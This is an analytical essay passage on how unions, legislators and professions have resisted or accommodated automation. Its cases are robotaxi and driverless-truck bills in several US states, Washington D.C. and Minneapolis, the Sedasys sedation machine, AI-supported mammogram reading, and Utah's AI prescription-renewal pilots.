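Someone who calls the cars "untested" ought to be able to say what evidence would change their mind, including a number of miles, a kind of crash and a human benchmark. The worry about Chicago's winter, for instance, could be tested in one season. At roughly 1,000 miles a week each, 200 cars would drive 3 million miles in a 15-week winter. They would have about 12 police-reportable crashes at the average human rate in the IIHS data, and about four at Waymo's present rate. If they had only four, the upper end of the confidence interval would be about ten, still below the human figure, and the cars would have passed. One winter would show little about deaths, and an objector who demands proof on deaths first is asking for several years' delay, the harm from which can be estimated using the sums above.

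Waymo should have to answer the same question. It said it had fixed the school-bus fault in November 2025, but most of the violations came afterwards. If the company is confident in its record, it could announce in advance how many more violations would make it take the cars off the road at school times.

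## Robotaxis and driverless trucks in the statehouses

American states have mostly decided for themselves whether vehicles may drive without a person on board. The unions' first big campaign on the question, in California in 2023, was about driverless trucks, which had almost no safety record. By 2026 they were also fighting robotaxis, whose largest operator had a good safety record.

### California's truck bills

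California already had rules for driverless cars and light delivery vehicles, but not for vehicles over 10,000 pounds. In January 2023 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles was gathering information for rules that would allow driverless trucks of up to 80,000 pounds. Democratic Assemblymember Cecilia Aguiar-Curry responded with a bill to require a human driver in every self-driving heavy truck, and more than 100 Teamsters joined her to announce it. According to *California explores allowing self-driving semitrucks despite stiff opposition* (Beam, 2023), the unions went to the legislature because their campaign contributions gave them far more influence there than with the governor's officials. This is a clear example of Mokyr's argument that people who expect to lose will try to move a decision to a friendlier forum.

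The speakers talked mainly about safety. Mike Fry, a truck driver for 27 years, described a car that had lost control and become wedged under his trailer. He knew not to brake hard, and drove slowly beside some bushes until they knocked the car free. "You cannot program instinct into a computer," he told the crowd. His story shows that an experienced driver can handle an emergency no engineer foresaw, but not how often a machine would do worse or how many crashes it would avoid by never getting tired. Lindsay Dougherty, a regional leader of the Teamsters, said that California had 500,000 commercial truck drivers and that if the union lost this fight, it would never get them back. Aguiar-Curry accepted that trucks might be ready to drive themselves in 30 or 40 years.

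Both chambers passed the bill by wide margins, but Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed it in September 2023, saying the department already had the powers it needed. Legislators passed a similar bill in 2024, which he also vetoed. In theory they had enough votes to override him, but California's legislature has not overridden a governor since about 1980. In April 2025 the department proposed rules to allow heavy driverless trucks on the roads.

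The old weight limit still applied while officials worked on the new rules. So although the unions lost both bills, they faced no driverless heavy trucks in California for more than two years, mostly because the rule-making was slow.

### The bills that stalled in 2026

By February 2026, 25 states had laws allowing driverless vehicles, according to the insurance news site Agency Checklists (2026), and companies were seeking such laws in more states. On 6 May, Bloomberg Government's *Push for Driverless Car Legalization Stalls in States Nationwide* (2026) reported that bills had stalled that year in at least eight states, including New York, Virginia, Oregon and Maryland, and attributed this to unions tied to the Teamsters and the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation. Pluribus News' *Teamsters pump the brakes on autonomous vehicle bills* adds Minnesota, Missouri and Washington state.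 In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul withdrew her own proposal to allow robotaxis in parts of the state.

The Teamsters have claimed that such bills failed in every state where they were introduced in 2026. The failures are real, but most bills in American legislatures fail, including many that nobody campaigns against, so a failed bill is weak evidence of a union's power. The details of particular cases are more useful evidence.

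### Massachusetts

Two rival bills were before the Massachusetts legislature in 2025. Waymo backed *An Act relative to providing multimodal transportation technologies* (2025), which would have let the state license vehicles to run without a driver. Each vehicle would have needed at least $1 million in liability coverage and the ability to stop safely on its own if its system failed. The bill would have prevented cities and towns from banning the vehicles or charging them special fees. It would still have required a human driver on board any vehicle of 10,000 pounds or more.

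The Teamsters backed a Massachusetts bill, *An Act relative to the safety of autonomous vehicles* (2025), that would have required a human safety operator, able to intervene, in any autonomous vehicle carrying passengers or goods.

The industry's bill already gave truck drivers the rule that Californian unions had failed to win, but the Teamsters still wanted legislators to reject the bill. They had some reason to, because many delivery vans weigh less than 10,000 pounds and a later legislature could repeal the exception for heavy vehicles once driverless cars were common.

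In June 2025, when unions rallied against the industry's bill at the State House, Darlene Lombos of the Greater Boston Labor Council said that driverless vehicles would displace about 70,000 app-based drivers and tens of thousands of Teamsters, and that nobody had studied the effects on workers, the environment or road safety, according to The Boston Globe's *Driverless car policy facing union, industry traffic jam*. Chiem Klot, an Uber driver, recalled taking a passenger with a piece of metal in his neck to the emergency room. Such help is a real benefit that crash rates do not capture, but it is rare, and a robotaxi's passenger could call an ambulance. Pedestrian and cyclist groups also objected, saying that the state's climate and infrastructure plans did not account for the extra mileage. At a committee hearing the same week, Waymo's representative cited the company's safety figures.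 That October the State Police Association joined the unions in supporting the human-operator bill, according to Revere Journal's *Mass. Teamsters push bill to require human control in driverless cars* (2025).

Neither bill became law. Massachusetts legislators sent the industry's bill to a study order on 6 April 2026 (BillTrack50, *MA H3634 Relative to providing multimodal transportation technologies*) and the union's bill to one on 9 April (BillTrack50). In Massachusetts a study order usually ends a bill's chances for the session.

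Meanwhile Eric Paley, the governor's economic development secretary, wanted to allow driverless cars another way, through a clause in the Mass Wins Act, an economic development bill. In meetings in April and May, labour leaders told him that the plan could eliminate union jobs and spread to trucking and public transport. The bill had no such clause, and neither chamber added one, according to *Maura Healey drops driverless-car plan after labor pushback* (Bennett, 2026).

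Wilkins (2026), in *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars*, gives much of the credit to the App Drivers Union, which represents some 70,000 Uber and Lyft drivers. The dates make this doubtful, because Governor Maura Healey filed the bill on 16 April (Massachusetts Governor's Office, *Governor Healey Files Mass Wins Act to Create Jobs, Lower Costs*, 2026) and the state didn't certify the union until 22 May. The union had been recruiting since January 2025 and took part in the talks, but so did older unions with money and long-standing links to legislators, so it seems fairer to credit the whole coalition. Mark Fagan, a transport consultant who teaches at Harvard, pointed out that unions are a large voting bloc, and Healey faced an election that November.

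The figure of 70,000 also overstates how organised the drivers are. The union needed support from 25% of active drivers to represent all of them, and it had 32%, according to GBH's *Mass. rideshare drivers become first in the U.S. to unionize* (2026). Nobody has to pay dues, so the union lacks the compulsion that Olson thought a large group needs. Under the procedure in the Massachusetts Department of Labor Relations' *Rideshare Driver Unionization*, either side could ask for a mediator from 18 November if they had not agreed a contract. If mediation fails and either side asks for arbitration, drivers who made at least 100 trips in the previous quarter must first vote on whether to send the dispute to arbitrators or drop the union.

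Any contract the app drivers win will cover Uber, Lyft and three smaller services. It cannot keep out Waymo, which has no drivers and would not be a party to it. The dockworkers could write a ban on automation into their contract because they bargain with the firms that would buy the machines, but the app drivers need a law to keep robotaxis out. If the drivers win better pay, robotaxis become a better investment, as automatic elevators did when operators' wages rose.

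Massachusetts still requires a licensed operator in autonomous vehicles being tested, and Waymo has been testing in Boston with someone at the wheel. Drivers' unions rallied again in Cambridge in October (Petersen, *Drivers' unions rally against Waymo*, 2026). In November, a group led by Jamey Tesler, a former state transport secretary, urged Healey's administration to put the transport department in charge of autonomous vehicles before they become widespread (Daily Hampshire Gazette, *Getting ahead of the driverless era in Massachusetts*, 2026). Healey has not said whether she will try again.

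### Illinois

Buckner's three-year trial in Illinois is much more cautious than the Massachusetts bill, but the Teamsters have opposed it just as firmly. Their council for Illinois and north-west Indiana, which has more than 125,000 members, says the act would let driverless cars and trucks onto Illinois roads within three years. It cites incidents in other states, including a Waymo that struck a child and another that blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting.

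The unions call the cars untested, but they have a tactical reason to oppose the trial in the bill. If the trial goes well, the state's transport department can extend it statewide without another vote, so the unions' best chance to stop the cars is while the decision is still up to legislators. A bill that required a second vote after three years would test their objection better, because they would keep their influence and lose only the argument that nobody knows how the cars perform in Illinois.

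Other groups are less hostile. The Active Transportation Alliance, which campaigns for walking, cycling and public transport, thinks robotaxis could help on the South and West Sides of Chicago, where some neighbourhoods have no train or bus nearby. But it worries about traffic and wants cities to keep some control. Buckner has written to the region's new transit agency to say that the cars and public transport can work together.

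The bill was still in committee in mid-November, and Shepherd expected Chicagoans to rely on human drivers for the near future. If the bill has not passed when the legislature's term ends in January 2027, it will lapse, and the sponsor would have to introduce a new one.

### Washington, D.C.

In the District of Columbia, the sponsor of a robotaxi bill offered the unions substantial concessions. Charles Allen, who chairs the council's transport committee, introduced the bill in May 2026 and held a ten-hour hearing in July with more than 80 witnesses. The Teamsters, the service employees' union and the transit workers' union all testified against it, saying that its safeguards did nothing for workers. Allen published a revised version on 10 November. *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize* (Rogers, 2026) compares it with the original.

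The new text gave rideshare drivers the right to form a union and bargain, which independent contractors generally lack under federal law. It limited each company to 200 cars and the city to 800, and only a new law could raise these limits. Officials could decide how many cars one remote operator could look after. Companies would pay 7.5 cents a mile, half the original fee, and $750 per car. Half of the money left after running costs would go to public transport. For the first three years, a quarter would go to retraining displaced drivers for jobs in the autonomous vehicle industry. Rogers thought paid rides would have been unlikely before 2028 even if the council had passed the bill at once.

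The retraining money would have been small. If 800 cars each drove 1,000 miles a week, roughly what Waymo's cars average now, the mileage fee would raise about $3.1 million a year. Retraining would get a quarter of that, or $780,000. If each car replaced four drivers, as the service employees estimate, 3,200 people would share it. With the $750 fees included, each would get less than $800 over three years, before running costs. To pay each of them $20,000 a year, the loss assumed in the earlier example of an invented city, the mileage fee would have to be about $1.54, roughly 20 times as high.

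Two days later the committee voted the bill down (Bash, 2026, *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails*). Collins (2026), in *Amid Questions About Workforce Development, Autonomous Vehicle Legislation Fails in Committee*, reported that members and activists had argued about jobs and public safety. Janeese Lewis George, a council member and by then the presumptive next mayor, had opposed moving quickly since October. In a post reproduced by Prince Of Petworth (2026), in *JLG*, she wrote that the city faced "a jobs crisis" and that rushing to legalise autonomous vehicles would be irresponsible when AI was expected to displace workers.

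This is a poor test of whether a union that feared for its survival would refuse a generous offer, as Acemoglu and Robinson's argument suggests. The money was far less than the drivers' losses, so Olson would also expect a refusal. The right to organise was worth more than the money, especially to the service employees' union, which could have recruited the drivers. But a union of rideshare drivers is worth less if their trade is about to shrink, and with an ally about to become mayor, the unions could reasonably hope to get the same right later without accepting robotaxis. The bill lapses at the end of December, when the council's current term ends.

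### Minneapolis

Minneapolis came closest to passing a human-presence rule. In September 2026 four of the 13 council members proposed that every self-driving car carry a licensed driver as a "safety monitor", with immediate access to the steering, brakes and accelerator, and that companies pay the monitors at least the minimum wage. The rule would have taken effect in October 2027. Its backers cited the San Francisco blackout and the thousands of rideshare drivers who could lose work (Rogelberg 2026, *Minneapolis is pushing for drivers to sit behind the wheel of Waymos*). Waymo called the proposal a "de facto ban".

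The arithmetic supports Waymo's description. If a robotaxi works 100 hours a week and covers 1,000 miles, a monitor paid about $16 an hour, roughly the city's minimum wage, would add $1.60 a mile, or $83,000 a year per car. For about the same money, the city could let the car run without a monitor and pay four displaced drivers $20,000 a year each. That would have been hard for the council to do, since it would have needed the power to collect the money as a fee, and drivers would have had to trust it to keep paying. But the comparison shows how expensive it is to protect incomes by putting a monitor in a car that does not need one.

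The Minneapolis City Council passed its driverless vehicle ordinance on 1 October, and Mayor Jacob Frey explained his veto on local television the next day, according to Longworth (2026) in *Minneapolis Mayor on robotaxi regulation veto*. He called the rule a back-door ban and said he wanted thoughtful safety regulation. An override needed nine votes. On 15 October seven members voted for it and five against, as CBS News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayor's veto on driverless vehicle ordinance* reported. Robin Wonsley, one of the supporters, promised another attempt, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayoral veto of autonomous rideshare rules* (2026). The same week, the council in neighbouring St. Paul asked its planning commission to study possible rules on safety, data-sharing and worker protection. Waymo is still testing in Minneapolis with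 people at the wheel, and Minnesota has no state law on driverless vehicles.

### What the transit workers' union asks for

The Amalgamated Transit Union (ATU), which represents bus drivers and other transit workers, has published the most precise list of union demands. The table sorts the seven measures in ATU's 2026 *State Legislative Agenda* by whether they address a hazard, protect jobs or do both.

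| Demand | Hazard, jobs or both | Why |
|---|---|---|
| No autonomous vehicles in public transport or school transport | Both | Children and disabled passengers may need an adult on board, but the ban would apply however safe the vehicles became |
| A licensed driver, able to take control, in every commercial vehicle carrying passengers and goods | Both | A driver can move a stalled vehicle, but the rule also keeps one job per vehicle for good |
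| Licensing, limits on hours, and drug and alcohol tests for test drivers and remote operators, who must be employees based in the state | Both | The tests and limits address a hazard; the rules on employment and location mainly protect jobs |
| Compulsory bargaining over autonomous vehicles, with advance notice to unions | Jobs | It gives workers a say over pace and terms and sets no safety requirement |
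| Full publication of safety data and of companies' use of remote operators | Hazard | Nobody can calculate most companies' crash rates without it |
| Accountability for manufacturers when vehicles break the law or cause harm | Hazard | Police in most states cannot even ticket a car that has no driver |
| Training for transit workers to run and maintain the vehicles, and help for displaced workers | Jobs | It eases the loss without delaying the machine |

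A company with a good record could easily accept the demands on data and accountability. California has already passed a law that lets police send the regulator a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. The demand for data is the strongest, because without mileage figures the public cannot tell a fleet like Waymo's from one like Cruise's. Some of the rules for remote operators are also sensible, since a tired or drunk person giving guidance to a car is dangerous wherever they sit. Requiring operators to be in the same state as the car is harder to justify on safety grounds, though it might help the state check their licences.

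The case for keeping staff on buses is stronger than the case for keeping drivers in taxis. The ATU says that its members help elderly and disabled passengers and watch over children on the way to school. The driver is often the only adult on a school bus. But an attendant who can't drive could do this work, so the argument supports requiring someone on board, not necessarily a licensed driver. The union also objects on cost, citing an autonomous shuttle in Jacksonville, Florida, that costs about $370 per rider. That cost is a good reason not to buy the shuttle, but it has no bearing on safety.

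The union weakens its case by calling the cars "untested" and dismissing favourable research as bought and paid for by the companies. Waymo did pay for much of the early research, but IIHS, which insurers fund, reached a similar conclusion in July 2026, after the union had drawn up its agenda.

### Are the unions just on the popular side?

Legislators who block driverless cars may simply be doing what voters want. In a February 2026 survey by the Pew Research Center, a non-profit with no stake in the matter, 71% of Americans said they would be at least somewhat uncomfortable riding in a driverless car. The Teamsters publicised a January survey of Illinois voters by Impact Research, a Democratic polling firm, without saying who had paid for it. Nearly two-thirds opposed allowing any driverless cars or trucks on the state's roads, and 78% opposed heavy driverless trucks. A majority named public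 safety as their main concern.

The two polls measure different things. Someone who would be nervous in a robotaxi can take another cab and may not mind other people riding in one. The Illinois question comes closer to the actual vote, but a union that chooses which results to publish will leave out unfavourable ones. The industry does the same. In February the Chamber of Progress, a technology lobby, gave Massachusetts legislators what it said were more than 40,000 signatures in favour of driverless vehicles, but the size of such a total depends mostly on how much effort went into collecting it.

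Public opinion probably didn't decide which states allow driverless cars, since there is little sign that those states had friendlier voters when they passed their laws. National polls were at least as hostile a few years ago, and Texas and Arizona let the cars in anyway. Newsom twice vetoed a rule for driverless trucks, the vehicles people seem to fear most, and stayed in office. Voters also tend to change their minds once the cars arrive. In San Francisco, polls by GrowSF, a local political group that favours robotaxis, found that support rose from under half of voters in 2023 to about two-thirds in 2025. GrowSF's sympathies may have inflated the level of support, but they would not explain the increase. Opinion elsewhere may have room to change too, since Pew found that only 5% of Americans have ever ridden in a driverless car. Fernandez and Rodrik would expect people to oppose a change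 until they learn how it affects them.

Polls showing public opposition probably still matter, because they make it less politically risky for a legislator to side with a union. The unions give politicians a reason to act on an opinion that few voters would otherwise base their vote on. In these cases the unions and the majority wanted the same thing, so nobody can cleanly separate their influence.

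### Cities and ride-hailing companies

City officials have their own objections. The industry's bill in Massachusetts would have stopped cities and towns from imposing any fee or rule specific to autonomous vehicles, and the Illinois bill would also keep cities from regulating them. Officials who have to clear stalled cars from their streets have good reason to want some authority over them. Waymo's supporters reply that rules that vary from town to town would be unworkable, which is partly true. A car that crosses a town line cannot easily follow different equipment rules, but it could pay a different congestion charge.

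Local control cannot explain everything, however, because the council in Washington has the powers of a city and most of those of a state. Allen's bill gave local officials strong control over the cars, including the power to stop an operator immediately if it threatened public safety. The bill still failed, and the argument over it was largely about jobs.

Uber and Lyft compete with Waymo, which sells rides through its own app, but they also work with robotaxi companies. Uber sells rides in Waymo's cars in Austin and Atlanta, and Lyft has made similar deals with autonomous vehicle companies. Both may soon be able to do without their drivers, including those now bargaining with them in Massachusetts. If robotaxis replace the drivers, Uber and Lyft would like to dispatch the robotaxis themselves. They therefore have no strong reason to defend the drivers, and may have a reason to support legalisation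 on terms that force robotaxi companies to work through apps like theirs.

### Where the same unions lost

The Teamsters also have members in Texas, Arizona, Florida, Georgia and Tennessee, where driverless cars carry paying passengers. At most about 5% of workers in those states belong to unions, compared with about 20% in New York and 13% to 16% in Illinois, Massachusetts, Oregon and Washington. This fits Olson's view that organisation counts for more than the size of the loss. Virginia and California don't fit the pattern. The 2026 bill failed in Virginia, where unions are about as weak as in Texas, and California has thousands of robotaxis although its unions are strong.

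Timing better explains California's policy. The state passed its autonomous vehicle law in 2012, before any company had a driverless taxi ready for the road, and left the details to regulators. In August 2023 the state's Public Utilities Commission voted to let Waymo and Cruise charge for rides throughout San Francisco at all hours, over the objections of city officials and drivers. Arizona's governor opened the state's roads by executive order, and Texas passed a permissive law in 2017 that barred cities from making their own rules. Most of these decisions came before drivers had seen driverless cars carry paying passengers. West Coast dockworkers likewise accepted robotic terminals in 2008, before their ports had any.

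Since then, the side that needed a new law has usually lost. Unions needed one in California, where Governor Newsom vetoed it twice, in Colorado, where Governor Jared Polis vetoed a similar truck bill in 2025, and in Minneapolis, where Mayor Frey also issued a veto. Companies needed new laws in Massachusetts, New York and Washington, D.C., and did not get them. Newsom, Polis, Frey, Healey and Hochul are all Democrats with union supporters, so party does not explain why the first three defied the unions and the last two gave way. A governor can veto a bill alone, but passing one also requires both chambers of the legislature.

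Unions can often block a bill where the law already requires a driver, but they have rarely won a new rule where it does not. Kentucky offers a possible compromise. In 2024 its Republican legislature legalised driverless vehicles over the Teamsters' opposition and a Democratic governor's veto, but required a licensed driver in trucks over 62,000 pounds until the middle of 2026. Because the requirement has an end date, drivers get some time to adjust and legislators don't have to repeal it.

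### Bills in Congress

The companies could avoid state-by-state restrictions if Congress passed a single national rule. Federal regulators set safety standards for vehicles, while states license drivers and write traffic laws. A self-driving car is both vehicle and driver, so a state can keep it out by requiring a licensed human driver.

In 2017 the House of Representatives passed the SELF DRIVE Act, which would have barred states from setting their own standards for how automated vehicles are designed or perform. The bill left out heavy trucks after the Teamsters lobbied against including them, and the Senate's version never reached a vote. Supporters have since introduced a new SELF DRIVE Act and, in 2025, the AMERICA DRIVES Act, which would let driverless trucks run between states and would override state laws requiring a person on board. The Trump administration supports the industry,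 but neither bill had cleared Congress by May 2026.

The truck bill would have the clearer effect. For trucks on interstate journeys, it would void any rule like the one Newsom vetoed, as well as the exception for heavy vehicles that the industry offered in Massachusetts. A ban on state performance standards would do less for robotaxis. Massachusetts could argue that requiring a licensed driver is a licensing rule, which states would still control, and the courts would have to decide.

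In Washington, driverless vehicles face opposition from members of both parties. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, said in 2025 that he would propose a federal law requiring a human operator in every autonomous vehicle.

### India and China

India's government has been more open than American politicians about protecting drivers' jobs. Nitin Gadkari, the transport minister, has said since 2017 that he will not allow driverless cars because they would put drivers out of work, and in 2023 he said 7 to 8 million jobs were at risk. Indian drivers won this protection without a strong union or a campaign, because a minister in a country with high unemployment could see the job losses coming and expected voters to care.

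The government has given up little so far by refusing. Drivers' wages in India are low, so a company saves much less by replacing a driver there than in Boston, and no company had a car that could cope with Indian traffic when Gadkari first spoke. The future loss could be large, since more than 150,000 people die on India's roads each year. But Waymo's record on mapped American streets is weak evidence of how a driverless car would do among motorcycles, handcarts and cattle, and a cheaper policy such as enforcing helmet laws could save many lives without putting anyone out of work.

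China took nearly the opposite course. The technology company Baidu built a fleet of several hundred robotaxis in Wuhan, with fares well below those of human drivers. In the summer of 2024 a local taxi company petitioned the authorities to limit the robotaxis, and drivers complained widely online, but the cars stayed. Baidu's robotaxi service gave 1.1 million rides in the last quarter of 2024 and 2.2 million in the second quarter of 2025. Chinese drivers cannot form independent unions or vote out a mayor, and the central government wants the country to lead in the technology.

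Chinese rules keep some people in work. Under national guidelines from December 2023, a fully autonomous taxi may run with no staff on board if the city agrees, but the company must have at least one remote operator for every three cars. Buses still need a driver or safety officer on board. The ministry presented the ratio as a safety measure, and it may well be one, since a remote operator responsible for 50 cars could not help them all in a blackout. The ratio also preserves a third of a job per car, though in an office instead of at the wheel. Allen's bill would have let officials in Washington, D.C., set a similar ratio.

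## Medicine and other licensed professions

In medicine, the people whose work a machine might replace often help decide whether anyone buys it, because patients don't buy sedation pumps or diagnostic software. Doctors can also decline to use a machine they distrust. Drivers who object to robotaxis, by contrast, have to persuade a legislature, and dockworkers have to persuade an employer, usually by threatening to strike.

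Professions have other powers that drivers lack. Members of a profession usually hold most of the seats on its licensing board, which enforces the rules on which tasks need a licence. Professional societies write guidelines for good practice. A court hearing a negligence case asks whether the doctor did what competent colleagues would have done, so a doctor who adopts a machine against the society's advice takes a legal risk. Senior members train the juniors. The American Medical Association owns the codes that US doctors use to bill insurers, and it convenes a committee that advises the government on what each service is worth.

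When a profession resists a machine in these ways, it is hard to tell from sales figures whether the machine failed because doctors feared it or because it wasn't very good.

### Sedasys

A colonoscopy is an examination of the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube. American gastroenterologists, who perform it, used to have two ways of sedating a patient. A nurse could give midazolam and an opioid, which wear off slowly, or an anaesthesiologist or nurse anaesthetist could give propofol, which wears off within minutes. Propofol's approved label limits its use to people trained in general anaesthesia, because a little too much can stop a patient's breathing. In 2000 Johnson & Johnson began work on Sedasys, a machine that would let the gastroenterologist's own team give propofol.

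The Food and Drug Administration's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2013) describes how the machine worked. The doctor entered a dose rate, and the machine gave a first dose over three minutes and then a steady infusion. It tracked the patient's oxygen, breathing, heart rate and blood pressure, and regularly prompted the patient to squeeze a handset. If oxygen in the blood fell to 92%, the machine paused the drug and resumed at a lower rate. If breathing stopped or oxygen fell further, it stopped the drug until a clinician restarted it. Only a clinician could raise the dose, and had to wait three minutes before raising it again.

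In a 2007 trial, the company randomly assigned 1,000 patients at eight centres to the machine or to the usual midazolam and opioid. The main measure was how far a patient's oxygen fell below 90%, multiplied by the number of seconds it stayed there, so a minute at 85% would score roughly 300.

| Result | Sedasys | Usual sedation |
|---|---|---|
| Average low-oxygen score, colonoscopy | 17.8 | 98.8 |
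| Colonoscopy patients with a low-oxygen episode | 5% | 15% |
| Average recovery time, colonoscopy | 2.7 minutes | 6.3 minutes |
| Doctors' satisfaction out of 100, colonoscopy | 92 | 76 |
| Patients sedated more deeply than intended, all procedures | 12 of 496 (2.4%) | 5 of 504 (1.0%) |

Among the 279 patients who had an upper endoscopy, in which a camera is passed down the throat, the machine's advantage in oxygen levels was small enough to be due to chance. So was the difference in over-sedation, which was what anaesthesiologists were worried about.

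The American Society of Anesthesiologists told the FDA that there was too little safety data, that the machine's monitoring had limits, and that it could not prevent or manage a loss of consciousness, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *ASA Responds to FDA's Rejection of Johnson & Johnson's Computer-Assisted Anesthesia Device*. The complaint about safety data was sound. None of the 496 patients in the Sedasys group died, but by the rule of three, that result is compatible with a true death rate as high as one in 165, and no hospital would tolerate a rate near that. A critic on The Health Care Blog added that the trial compared two different drugs as well as a machine and a nurse, and that doctors naturally preferred propofol. The trial did not compare the machine with an anaesthesiologist.

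Whether that matters depends on whom the machine would have replaced. Michael Basista, a gastroenterologist in Toledo, Ohio, told a reporter that he usually sedated patients himself with a drug such as midazolam, because anaesthesiologists were hard to find at his hospital (Americus Times-Recorder's *Sedation device could replace doctors* (2015)). The trial made the right comparison for his patients, but it gave no evidence on whether the machine was safer for patients who would otherwise have had an anaesthesiologist.

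An FDA advisory panel voted 8–2 in 2009 to recommend approval with conditions, but the agency rejected Sedasys in 2010, citing the over-sedated patients and an untested training programme. It approved the machine in May 2013, for healthy adults only. One team member had to watch the patient and do nothing else, and an anaesthesia professional had to be on site for emergencies. The company could get this second requirement lifted by passing two further studies. One, of 866 patients, would fail if a single alarm was missed. The other, of 7,430 patients, would fail if anaesthesia staff had to rescue two patients, or one if poor training was to blame. The on-site requirement, unlike the Arkansas law on train crews, specified the evidence needed to lift it.

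HealthLeaders reported that the society had dropped its outright opposition once approval looked likely and pushed instead for restrictive guidelines, which it issued in 2014 without endorsing the machine. Johnson & Johnson launched Sedasys that October. By May 2015 four American hospitals were using it, and the company withdrew it in March 2016.

The machine cost $150 to $200 per patient, while an anaesthesiologist's fee could reach $2,000. But American anaesthesiologists usually bill separately from the hospital, so much of the saving would have gone to insurers and patients, while the hospital paid for the machine. The hospital could gain from faster recovery, and an administrator in Toledo hoped to add two or three procedures to each room's usual 15 a day. Small clinics with no anaesthesia staff on site could not use the machine.

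The machine also did less than many doctors wanted. It was approved for moderate sedation, in which the patient can still respond, but doctors who use propofol usually sedate patients more deeply, whatever the guidelines recommend. In *High Incidence of Burst Suppression during Propofol Sedation for Outpatient Colonoscopy*, researchers monitored the brain activity of 119 patients, and 118 of them reached a depth consistent with general anaesthesia. Goudra, Singh and Chandrasekhara (2014) warned in *SEDASYS®, airway, oxygenation, and ventilation* that the machine might even raise costs because colonoscopies often need deep sedation.

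Accounts differ on why the machine failed. National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Case study* names the anaesthesiologists' opposition first, along with the narrow range of procedures and the poor return for hospitals. Mahmoud and Mason (2018), in *Recent advances in intravenous anesthesia and anesthetics*, blame the machine, saying that it could lower the dose but not raise it, that it was too slow for a busy endoscopy unit, and that moderate sedation satisfied neither patients nor doctors. Both work in anaesthesiology departments, and they don't mention their colleagues' lobbying. But the company had planned from the start to provide only moderate sedation, so the lobbying cannot explain that limit. Johnson & Johnson was also cutting about 3,000 jobs in its device business when it gave up, according to Gapinski, in *Ethicon Pulling Sedasys Anesthesia System*. Most likely,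 a machine of limited use that saved money mostly for people who weren't buying it would have struggled anyway, and professional opposition delayed it and made its market smaller still.

The anaesthesiologists were right that the evidence was limited. Their stronger claim, that no machine could do the job safely, remains untested because the company gave up before further studies could justify removing the on-site condition.

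### Two radiologists or one

European guidelines for breast-cancer screening recommend double reading, in which two radiologists separately examine each mammogram (an X-ray of the breast). The Swedish MASAI trial, led by the radiologist Kristina Lång, randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI support. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, two read those scoring 10, and the AI marked suspicious areas for them.

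Radiologists in the AI group found 338 cancers, against 262 in the other group, and did 44% fewer readings. More detections are not necessarily better, since some cancers found at screening would never have caused harm. Interval cancers are a better measure, because they appear between one screening and the next and include those the radiologists missed. Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in January 2026 that there were 82 interval cancers among 53,043 women in the AI group (1.55 per 1,000) and 93 among 52,872 in the other (1.76 per 1,000). The ratio was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. This ruled out a rise of more than 20%, which was the condition the researchers had set beforehand for accepting AI support.

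The evidence that AI support is at least as good as double reading is therefore strong, though it comes from one country and one AI product, and nobody yet knows the effect on deaths. It is also unclear how many of the 76 extra cancers found would have caused harm, since there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Later screening rounds should show whether radiologists were finding dangerous cancers earlier.

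The trial calls into question the rule that two people must read every mammogram, but not the American federal requirement that at least one must, because a radiologist read every image in both groups. In an earlier Swedish study of 55,581 women, Dembrower and colleagues (2023) found that AI alone would have flagged 246 cancers, compared with 250 for two radiologists. That suggests the requirement for one human reader may one day be open to challenge too, but radiologists in the study still decided together which flagged women to call back.

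Radiologists had little reason to oppose the MASAI trial, because many screening programmes are short of radiologists and nobody in the trial lost the right to read mammograms. A profession that controls its own standards can relax them faster than a legislature can, provided the change doesn't threaten its members' work.

### Utah's prescription pilots

Utah has gone further by letting software do work the law reserves for licensed people. In 2024 its legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can temporarily waive state rules for a company testing a product. In January 2026 the office let the company Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions. In the autumn it added Nolla Health, whose AI issues first prescriptions for acne. The table draws on *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026), *The Chatbot Will See You Now* (Dinsmore),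 *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) and *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026).

| | Doctronic | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Renewing existing prescriptions for certain chronic conditions | First prescriptions and refills of acne treatments applied to the skin |
| Off limits | Controlled drugs, new prescriptions, changes of treatment | Severe acne, oral medicines, anything outside a pre-approved list |
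| Price | $4 a renewal | From $4.99 a month |
| First stage | A doctor approves every renewal in advance, for the first 250 in each class of drug | A doctor approves every prescription in advance, for 100 patients |
| Second stage | A doctor reviews each renewal soon after the AI issues it | A doctor reviews prescriptions daily, after the AI issues them, for 500 patients |
| Third stage | Doctors check a random sample of about 10% | Doctors check a sample every week |

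The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the Doctronic agreement only after the service went live. On 20 April, 11 of its 14 members signed a letter asking the state to suspend it. They argued that every refill requires a fresh judgment about doses, side effects and other drugs, and that patients who refill without one may stay on outdated treatment for years. For example, a pharmacist told Drug Topics (2026) that the AI cannot measure the blood pressure of a patient renewing lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) supported the board in May, and the American College of Physicians (2026) pressed for strong safeguards in June.

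The state refused the day after the board's letter, pointing out that a doctor was still approving every renewal and that the board's role is only advisory. In Mokyr's account, workers whose occupations are threatened by a technology try to move the decision to a friendlier forum. Utah's legislature had instead moved it away from doctors, by giving a new office the power to waive rules they would otherwise have helped to enforce.

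Utah reported that reviewing doctors agreed with Doctronic's AI in 91% of cases, and in 97% after a second review (Yesil, 2026, *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills*). The second review therefore settled about two-thirds of the disagreements in the AI's favour. But most refill requests are routine, and if doctors approve nine in ten, a program that approved everything would agree with them 90% of the time. A more useful figure would be how often the AI catches the few requests that a doctor should refuse. Nolla's claim that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations has the same weakness.

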